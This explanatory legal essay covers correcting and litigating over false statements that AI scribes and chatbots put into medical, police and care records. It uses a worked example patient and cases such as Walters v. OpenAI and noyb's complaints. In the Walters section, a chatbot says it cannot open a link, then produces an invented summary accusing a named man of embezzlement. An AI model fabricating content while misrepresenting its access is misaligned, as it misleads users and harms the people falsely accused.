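The GDPR gives stronger rights, but they can be hard to enforce. In the UK, a person can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator. If the ICO doesn't respond, a tribunal can order it to deal with the complaint or report on progress. But the solicitor Ashby explains in *Rectification Of Inaccuracies Within Medical Records* that the tribunal can't overturn the ICO's decision in such a case. Someone who thinks the ICO got it wrong would need judicial review or a claim in the ordinary courts, and either can cost far more than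 a complaint.

### When the claim is an opinion

Organisations often refuse to correct an attribution because it is a professional's opinion. Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) help show when that is a good reason to refuse.

In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see the exam paper he had failed. The CJEU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data, and that their accuracy depended on their purpose. An exam paper records what a candidate knew that day, so a wrong answer is accurate data, and the candidate can't correct it afterwards. The data would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up two candidates' papers, or if the comments didn't correctly record the examiner's assessment.

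The example about comments also fits AI drafts. If an AI scribe writes "Has depression" and the doctor never thought so, the note misreports her assessment. Daniel only has to show that the opinion wasn't the doctor's, without arguing about the diagnosis itself, and the first draft would be good evidence. But if the doctor now says she did think he was depressed, he will probably have to settle for adding his own view to the record.

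The other ruling, *Deldits* (2025), concerns how much proof an organisation can demand. According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), Hungary recognised VP, an Iranian national, as a refugee on the basis of transgender identity. VP's medical certificates gave a male gender identity, but the asylum register still listed VP as female. The CJEU again linked accuracy to purpose. It held that the authority could require relevant and sufficient evidence that the entry was wrong, but not proof of surgery. By the same reasoning, a hospital could ask Daniel to point to the recording, but it would be hard to justify asking for a psychiatrist's certificate that he has never been depressed.

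National courts don't always extend *Deldits* to other registers. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a woman who relied on it to try to change her sex entry in Hungary's civil register. She argued that the entry should match her appearance and social relations, which were female. Hungary's supreme court rejected her claim.

Under UK guidance, it is difficult to call an opinion inaccurate, but the record should make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. This works badly for AI drafts if nobody checks whether the named person ever held the opinion. For example, if the word "evasive" came from the software, labelling it as the interviewer's view would make the record worse.

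### Why organisations keep the original

Hospitals often have a good reason to keep a diagnosis that turned out to be wrong. The ICO's *Your right to get your data corrected* gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses an illness that the patient doesn't have. The record should probably include both the first diagnosis and the final findings, because together they describe the patient's treatment accurately. Without the first diagnosis, a later doctor might not understand why the patient took a drug.

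The original entry can also be evidence. A patient who sues over a wrong treatment needs to show what the doctor read, and auditors may need the original too. An organisation that can silently rewrite old notes could hide its own mistakes.

The ICO's example is about a diagnosis that a doctor made. If software invented the diagnosis instead and nobody acted on it, it isn't part of the patient's treatment, so the organisation can move it from the main note to a separate version history. If someone did act on it, the note needs a short explanation, such as "Referred to the diabetes clinic because of a false entry, since corrected".

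### Police files

Under a separate EU directive on police data, police must distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible. The directive also allows for a witness statement being wrong but correctly recorded. If a witness said that Daniel ran, the police can keep the statement even if he didn't, because the record accurately reports what the witness said. They can't defend "Daniel fled to avoid the police" on that ground if neither a witness nor the officer said it.

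The UK has similar rules. Cumbria Police offer to help people write a "disputed information marker", a statement of their concerns that is kept with the disputed data. If police need the original wording as evidence, they must restrict its use instead of changing it. They can also limit what people see, for example to protect an investigation. In some of these cases, the person can ask the regulator to check the file on their behalf, but may learn little about the result.

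US routes are much narrower. The federal Privacy Act lets people seek amendments to many federal records, but it allows law enforcement agencies to exempt criminal investigation files. It also doesn't cover local police. People can challenge mistakes in their criminal history, but that is mostly a list of arrests and outcomes and wouldn't normally include a sentence about why Daniel left a fight.

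Daniel could ask a US police department to attach a supplementary report with a link to the footage. The department may refuse unless state or local law gives him a right to this. If prosecutors have charged him, his lawyer should send them the footage at once and challenge the sentence in the criminal case, since a separate correction request could take longer than the plea negotiations. Even if the charge is dismissed or the record is sealed, the false sentence may remain in the department's own copy.

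The Privacy Act is more useful for ordinary federal records. Under a federal regulation published on govinfo, if the federal health department rejects an appeal over one of its records, it must mark the record as disputed and include the person's statement with later disclosures. It also sends the statement to earlier recipients if it has a list of them.

### Care files that people may never read

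Adult social-care clients and children in care have the same basic right to accurate data, but many of them will never use it. A six-year-old won't ask for a file, and an adult with dementia may not know that one exists. In the UK, social services can also withhold information if disclosing it would be likely to seriously harm someone's health.

A parent can usually request a correction for a young child, and an attorney or court-appointed deputy may be able to do so for an adult who can't make the decision. But these people can have interests of their own. If an AI draft turns a child's "Mum was asleep" into "Mother was drunk", the mother can challenge the claim about herself, though the council may have to withhold parts of the file from her to protect the child. If the draft falsely says that the child lies, and the mother is under investigation, she may prefer to leave the error uncorrected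 because it could discredit what the child says about her.

Councils in England generally have to keep the case record of a child in care until the child's 75th birthday. A person who reads their file at 30, long after the council deleted the recording, may find a false claim that social workers relied on for years.

Gloucestershire County Council's *Can my request be refused?* says that when someone disputes a professional's opinion in a care record, the council labels it as an opinion, names its author where appropriate, and adds the person's own view, so that later decision-makers can read both. This is fair when two people really disagree. If the words came from an AI draft, the council should first ask the social worker whether they ever held that opinion.

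Checking the record before the file is closed would be better. A social worker could go through each diagnosis, motive and trait with the person at the next visit, while the recording still exists. For a child or an adult who can't follow the conversation, an independent advocate could compare the claims with the recording.

### A false diagnosis, from discovery to correction

Suppose that Daniel lives in England and his GP practice deletes recordings after 90 days:

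| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 2 | An AI scribe writes "Has depression". The doctor signs the note, and the practice adds a code. |
| March 9 | The practice refers Daniel to a sleep clinic and includes the diagnosis. |
| May 5 | Daniel sees the letter. He asks for his record and its audit trail, and asks the practice to keep the recording and restrict the claim. |
| May 7 | The practice stops the deletion and marks the claim as disputed. |
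| May 28 | Daniel receives the recording and the first draft. |
| June 1 | He sends the short request quoted above. |
| June 15 | The doctor confirms that she made no diagnosis. The practice replaces the sentence, removes the code and moves the original to the version history. |
| June 16 | It notifies the recipients and gives Daniel the list. |
| July 6 | Daniel asks the sleep clinic for its record and finds that a later letter repeats the diagnosis. |
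| July 20 | The clinic corrects its file and sends the practice a new letter. |

Without the request to keep it, the recording would have been deleted on May 31. The practice had until June 5 to answer his request for the record, so even a reply within the deadline could have come after the recording was gone.

The clinic's letter is easy to miss because it has a different author and date. If the practice filed it after correcting its own note, the diagnosis would be back in the record with what looked like a specialist's support. Daniel needs to check every place to which the claim may have spread:

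| Where a copy may survive | What should happen to it |
|---|---|
| The practice's list of conditions and his patient app | The practice removes the code and checks that the app updates. |
| The sleep clinic's record and later letters | The clinic corrects both and replaces letters it has sent. |
| An AI summary of his file | The practice deletes it and makes a new one from the corrected record. |
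| A report to an insurer or employer | The practice sends a correction, and Daniel asks the recipient to confirm it. |
| Screening or research lists built from codes | Whoever runs the list updates or removes his entry. |
| The scribe vendor's saved draft | The practice keeps it apart as evidence, then has the vendor delete it. |
| Backups | The practice reapplies the correction if it ever restores one. |

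A year later, he should ask for one more copy, because an old letter or a restored backup can bring the claim back.

In the US, the provider would have had until July 31 to answer the request of June 1, or August 30 with an extension. Tracing the copies would also be harder. HIPAA lets patients ask for a list of disclosures from the past six years, but the list can leave out disclosures for treatment, payment or the provider's own operations, so the sleep clinic and the insurer might both be missing. Daniel would have to work out from his appointments and insurance statements who had received the diagnosis, and name them in his request.

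### The complaints against OpenAI

A chatbot can also generate false claims that aren't in anyone's file. The best-known complaints about this come from noyb, a data-protection organisation in Vienna.

In April 2024, noyb complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. The complaint didn't name him, but noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that it was him. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the date. The regulator tried to settle the matter and later passed it to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, still listed the complaint as pending in December 2025.

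The second complaint is about a far worse error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The crimes and the sentence were false, but the number of sons and the home town it gave were correct. noyb (2025) complained to Norway's regulator that March, asking for an order to delete the output and fine-tune the model, a temporary limit on processing his data, and a fine.

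noyb argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model. But Ireland's regulator has been in charge since at least June 2025, and in late November 2026 noyb still listed the complaint as pending. Neither complaint has therefore settled what OpenAI has to do.

A model's output is harder to correct than a file because there may be no entry to change. The model generates each answer from billions of numbers, and the murder story may never have existed until ChatGPT wrote it. A company has several options, each with a weakness:

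- **Block the answer.** This can stop the story from appearing, but it may also block true statements about other people with the same name.
- **Search the web first.** This gives the model something to work from, but good sources about a private person may not exist.
- **Fine-tune the model.** The new answer may not carry over to a differently worded question. Training it to describe a private man correctly also means giving it more information about him.
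- **Retrain the model.** This is very expensive, and if the story was never in the training data, removing data won't stop the model from inventing another.

ChatGPT stopped calling Holmen a murderer after OpenAI added web search, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). noyb argues that this isn't enough, because false data may remain inside the model and the GDPR applies to internal data too. Hamburg's data-protection regulator disagrees, holding that language models don't contain personal data, although their outputs can. Under Hamburg's view, a company could comply by preventing the false output, while under noyb's it would also have to change the model.

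Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears fictional or factual. The output about Holmen read like a news summary, so there is a strong case that it appeared factual.

Most people with a false claim in a record can seek a correction before these questions are settled. Once a clinic saves "Has depression" in Daniel's file, the sentence is stored data about him, regardless of how the law treats the model that wrote it. He can ask the clinic to correct the file without asking the vendor to change the model. The vendor still needs to know about the error, because the same model could write the same sentence about another patient who isn't sleeping.

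## Suing over a false claim in a record

Correcting a record doesn't compensate someone who has already lost a job because of a false claim in it. To get compensation, that person usually has to sue. The obvious first claim to consider is defamation, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation.

Suppose Daniel goes to hospital with back pain and asks for the tablets that helped last time. The AI scribe writes "Manipulative, drug-seeking patient. Has schizophrenia", though nobody said anything like that. The doctor signs the note. The hospital sends it to the occupational health nurse at a delivery company that has offered Daniel a job, and the company withdraws the offer.

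### What Daniel has to prove

The rules differ between countries and between US states, but in most of the US Daniel would have to prove five things.

The note must contain a false statement of fact that would make other people think less of him. He has no case if an unsupported claim is true. Some of the most dangerous errors, such as a wrongly recorded aspirin allergy, don't qualify either, because having an allergy doesn't make people think less of someone.

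The statement must also identify Daniel. This is rarely a problem with a record, because it has his name and date of birth on it. Readers will think a note filed under his name is about him, even if it describes another patient.

Publication means that the statement reached someone other than Daniel. He can prove this because the company's nurse read it. Proving it would be harder if the note had never left the hospital, because some states don't count messages between colleagues who have a reason to see them as publication. If only a program had processed the diagnosis code, as may have happened before the London patient's screening invitation, there might be no publication, since defamation normally requires a person to understand the words.

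A private person suing in the US usually also has to prove fault, which means at least negligence. A doctor who signed the note 15 seconds after opening it would struggle to show reasonable care, and the audit trail can prove the timing. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. English law has no general fault requirement, so more depends on the defences.

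Finally, Daniel needs to show harm. An email from the company that mentions the note would be strong evidence. Many states presume harm from certain accusations, such as committing a serious crime. In England, he would have to show that the note had seriously harmed his reputation or was likely to.

### Facts and opinions about a patient

In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the US Supreme Court declined to give opinions blanket protection. Someone who writes "in my opinion" can still be liable if the statement implies a fact that evidence could prove false. The three claims about Daniel differ a lot on this point:

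| Words in the note | What a reader would probably understand | Could evidence prove it false? |
|---|---|---|
| "Has schizophrenia" | A qualified person has diagnosed him. | Yes; his records and doctors can show that nobody has. |
| "Drug-seeking" | He is faking or exaggerating pain to get drugs. | Sometimes; a scan or the recording may help. |
| "Manipulative" | He tends to influence people dishonestly. | Rarely, unless the note implies a particular incident. |

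If a psychiatrist had examined Daniel and diagnosed schizophrenia, a court might treat the diagnosis as a professional opinion, even if other psychiatrists disagreed. But nobody made this diagnosis, so Daniel's strongest ground for suing is the record's statement that he "has schizophrenia".

"Drug-seeking" is a harder case, because Daniel did ask for a drug, and the doctor could argue that the words mean only that. But a nurse deciding whether to let Daniel drive a van would probably read them as an accusation of dishonesty. The label alone also suggests that the doctor knows more than the note reveals. It would be safer for the doctor to write "Asked for the tablets he had last time; I suspect drug-seeking", because this gives the facts and lets the reader judge the suspicion.

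A man would probably lose if he sued over a note that only called him "manipulative". If the note also falsely said that he had told two nurses different stories, he could sue over that statement.

English law has a defence of honest opinion, which fails if the claimant shows that the defendant didn't hold the opinion. A doctor who admits never having thought Daniel was manipulative therefore can't use it, but one who says they read that description in the draft and agreed with it might be able to.

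### Privileges that protect record-keepers

Even if Daniel proves all five elements, he could lose because of a privilege, a rule that protects some statements even when they are false. The most important one for records is qualified privilege. It covers statements between people who have a duty or a legitimate interest in giving and receiving the information, such as a doctor writing to a specialist. Without it, a doctor might hesitate to warn a colleague about a suspected addiction. The hospital would claim this privilege for its note to the nurse, and might also point out that Daniel signed a release form. The release protects the hospital less if he had no reason to expect a false diagnosis.

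A defendant can lose the privilege by sending the statement to people who don't need it, or by knowing that it is false or being reckless about its truth. In the US, recklessness generally requires serious doubts about the truth, and failing to investigate isn't enough. A doctor who never read "has schizophrenia" in an AI draft had no doubts about it, so carelessness might, oddly, preserve the privilege. Daniel could reply that a doctor who knows the tool invents diagnoses and still signs notes without reading them is deliberately avoiding the truth, which US courts can treat as reckless.

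His argument may be easier to make in England. In *Horrocks v Lowe* (1974), the House of Lords said that someone who publishes a false statement "without considering or caring" whether it is true is treated as if they knew it was false. It also said that carelessness alone isn't enough. No court seems to have applied either country's rule to a signed AI draft.

Official documents often have stronger protection. Witnesses can't normally be sued for defamation over their testimony, even if they lie, though they can be prosecuted for perjury. Some US states give police reports the same absolute protection and others give them only a qualified privilege, so a false statement in a police report, such as "Daniel fled to avoid the police", is a poor basis for a defamation suit. A newspaper that accurately repeats the statement from the report is usually protected too. US law also bars defamation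 claims against the federal government, so a patient with a false claim in their record at a federal veterans' hospital would need a different remedy.

For credit and background reports, the FCRA limits defamation, privacy and negligence claims based on information that a person learned through disclosures made under the Act. The limit protects reporting agencies, the businesses that supply them and the users of their reports, unless someone supplied false information with malice or a wilful intent to injure. A second provision blocks some state-law claims against businesses that supply information, and courts disagree about how the two provisions interact. In exchange, the FCRA lets people sue for negligent and wilful violations of the Act, which is usually a better choice. These rules don't apply to the hospital's note because it isn't a consumer report.

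### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The first US judgment in a defamation case over text invented by a chatbot went against the plaintiff. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) describes how Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links, but after he tried several more times, it produced a summary anyway. According to this summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money. The lawsuit had nothing to do with embezzlement, and Riehl found within an hour and a half that the summary was wrong.

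In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI on three grounds:

- **No defamatory meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI warned users about errors, and Riehl didn't believe the accusation.
- **No fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading. Knowing that a model sometimes makes mistakes isn't negligence by itself. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice, and he couldn't.
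- **No damages.** Walters admitted that the text hadn't harmed him. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman considers the suit so weak that readers can learn little from it about stronger ones. He also points out that if general warnings are enough to defeat a claim, nothing is left to litigate. He adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts then use to judge it.

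Daniel's case differs from Walters's on each ground. The doctor is in a position like Riehl's, having been in the room and probably seen the vendor's warnings. But the company's nurse saw a hospital note with a doctor's signature and no warning, and had good reason to believe it. Daniel is a private person, so he needs to prove only negligence, and he lost a job.

A warning in the note might help the defendants, but perhaps not much. In a California police report, the AI notice comes with the officer's signed verification of the facts, and a reader could reasonably rely on the verification. Daniel should still avoid Walters's mistakes by hiring an expert who can explain how a careful hospital checks drafts, and by asking for a correction before he sues.

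### Wolf River Electric and Robby Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm than Walters had. It says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and cited sources that contained no such claim. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), one customer cited the Google results when cancelling a $150,000 contract. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million.

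Google moved the case to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline for doing so, and in January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota's state courts. No ruling on the defamation claim itself seems to have appeared since. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the case is considerably stronger than some earlier ones because Wolf River is apparently not a public figure and can point to lost contracts. Daniel could point to the withdrawn job offer in the same way.

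Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has sued two companies. He sued Meta because its chatbot generated a false claim that he had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. They settled in August 2025, so no court decided the case, and Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias in AI.

Robert Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements by its AI tools, including invented accusations of rape and a criminal record. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). She said Delaware law doesn't require a reader to have believed the statement, which makes part of the reasoning in Walters's case less useful to Google. She also declined to consider Google's warnings yet, because she couldn't tell how they were worded or which users had seen them.

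Starbuck's evidence is weaker than this outcome might suggest. He alleges that Google's AI gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 people and that its makers deliberately biased it, citing what he says are the AI's own admissions. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a tool he accuses of constant lying. Adams allowed the allegations because, at this stage, a Delaware plaintiff only has to show that a claim is possible. But a chatbot's account of its own design can be as unsupported as its account of a crime, and Starbuck will need company records or testimony to prove either allegation. Google also assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams didn't have to decide whether it can.

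A lawsuit can survive a motion to dismiss and still fail. Walters's case survived one in January 2024, according to his brief to the Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), but he lost 16 months later.

### German courts hold developers directly responsible

In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. Grok had posted on X that taxpayers' money funded Campact, a German campaign group that relies on donations. The court held xAI responsible for the post, which had appeared on Grok's own account.

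The Munich Regional Court I (2026) reached a similar result in May 2026, after Google's AI Overviews falsely linked a publishing business to subscription scams. *A German Ruling on AI Overviews* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts have long treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible for what they display, meaning that they become liable if they fail to act after someone alerts them to a clear violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable, so the company could be liable even before anyone complained. The court's interim injunction bans the false statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal.

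According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the court gave three reasons: the Overviews are newly written text, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would have no remedy if courts treated them as search results. An AI scribe also generates new text and can add claims that nobody made. But Daniel would have a remedy without suing the developer, because a doctor signed the note. The German decisions also concern text that went straight to the public, so they don't settle who is responsible for a draft that a professional has to approve.

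### Who published the note?

Daniel can sue the doctor, the hospital and the developer, because more than one defendant can be responsible for the same statement.

The argument for holding the doctor liable is that signing a record adopts its words. The doctor also knew what had happened in the room and was the last person who could remove the false diagnosis. *Walters* gives people who pass on AI text particular reason to be careful. According to an analysis by AEI, a US think tank, the ruling encourages journalists to verify chatbot answers instead of relying on them negligently. In the doctor's defence, the hospital may have chosen the tool and booked 25 patients a day, leaving too little time to check the drafts. Making the doctor pay all the damages would give the hospital little reason to change the tool or the schedule.

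The hospital stored the note and sent it to the company. It can also change the tool, the schedule and the review procedure for every doctor at once. Employers are generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work, so Daniel may not need to prove that the hospital itself was careless, although some doctors are independent contractors. However, the hospital can't listen to every visit, so it has to rely on its doctors' signatures, and it has a good claim to qualified privilege. I would still put most of the responsibility on the hospital, because even a careful doctor can't check notes properly if the system leaves no time for it.

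The developer's software generated the words, and the developer is best placed to find out how often it invents diagnoses. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. The legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that it doesn't protect AI-generated text. The developer would have a better argument for protection if the doctor had dictated "drug-seeking" and the scribe had transcribed it.

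The developer's best defence is that it delivered a draft to a professional who had heard the conversation and agreed to check it. If the doctor had deleted the sentence, nobody else would have read it. This makes the developer harder to sue successfully for defamation than the hospital, though much depends on how it sold the product. A developer that advertises notes "ready to sign" can't easily argue that it expected doctors to check every line.

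### When someone reports the error

Until someone complains, a developer can say it knew only that its model sometimes makes mistakes, and in Walters's case that knowledge wasn't enough to prove actual malice. A specific complaint weakens that defence. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements in his suit. Adams held that if the letters identified the false claims and the responsible people did nothing, this could help prove actual malice.

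The plaintiff will have to show that the knowledge reached the people responsible for the output. Google argued that a letter to its lawyers wasn't enough, and Adams left the question open. Someone who complains to a scribe vendor should therefore ask which team handles false statements and get written confirmation that the team has received the complaint.

A complaint to the vendor can help in later lawsuits, though it doesn't replace a correction request to the hospital. If the vendor learns that its scribe records requests for pain relief as "drug-seeking" and doesn't fix it, the next patient affected has better evidence of negligence.

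If Daniel shows the hospital that nobody has diagnosed him with schizophrenia, and the hospital then sends the same note to another employer, it will have a much harder time claiming that it acted in good faith.

### Negligence without defamation

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm that the breach caused. It doesn't require a damaged reputation, so it can cover errors that defamation law doesn't. For example, if a record falsely lists an aspirin allergy and a doctor therefore withholds aspirin during a heart attack, the patient or family could sue for negligence. They would have to prove that withholding the aspirin caused harm, which can be difficult when the patient was already seriously ill.

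A negligence claim is a less reliable way to recover for a lost job, because many US courts won't let someone use it to avoid the limits on defamation claims. English law is more generous in at least one situation. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords held that an employer can owe a former employee a duty of care when writing a reference. Qualified privilege would have defeated a defamation claim, since the employer had not acted maliciously, but it didn't defeat the negligence claim. The same issue could arise when an employer turns a personnel file into a reference, whether or not AI drafted the file.

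The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under it, a person injured by a defective scribe could claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, but not damage to reputation or lost income alone, so it would help the heart patient more than Daniel.

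### When correction is the better choice

For most people, a correction is more useful than a lawsuit. It is usually free, and it can stop the next employer or doctor from reading the false claim. A damages award doesn't change any of the copies. A defamation suit can also spread the false claim, because "drug-seeking" and "schizophrenia" would appear in court papers that the public may be able to read. The hospital's lawyers could ask for Daniel's other medical records to check whether the claims are true.

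A suit makes more sense when the loss is large and provable, or when an organisation keeps sending a claim after learning it is false. Daniel's withdrawn job offer may be such a loss. In the EU and UK, he could also seek compensation under data-protection law for harm from inaccurate data, without proving defamation.

Daniel shouldn't wait for the correction process to finish before seeing a lawyer. The deadline for a defamation claim is one year in England and in many US states, and it often runs from publication, even if the person finds out much later. A US provider can take up to 90 days to answer a correction request, and that time normally counts towards the deadline. If the hospital offers to settle, he should ask it to correct the note and write to everyone who received it, as well as pay him.
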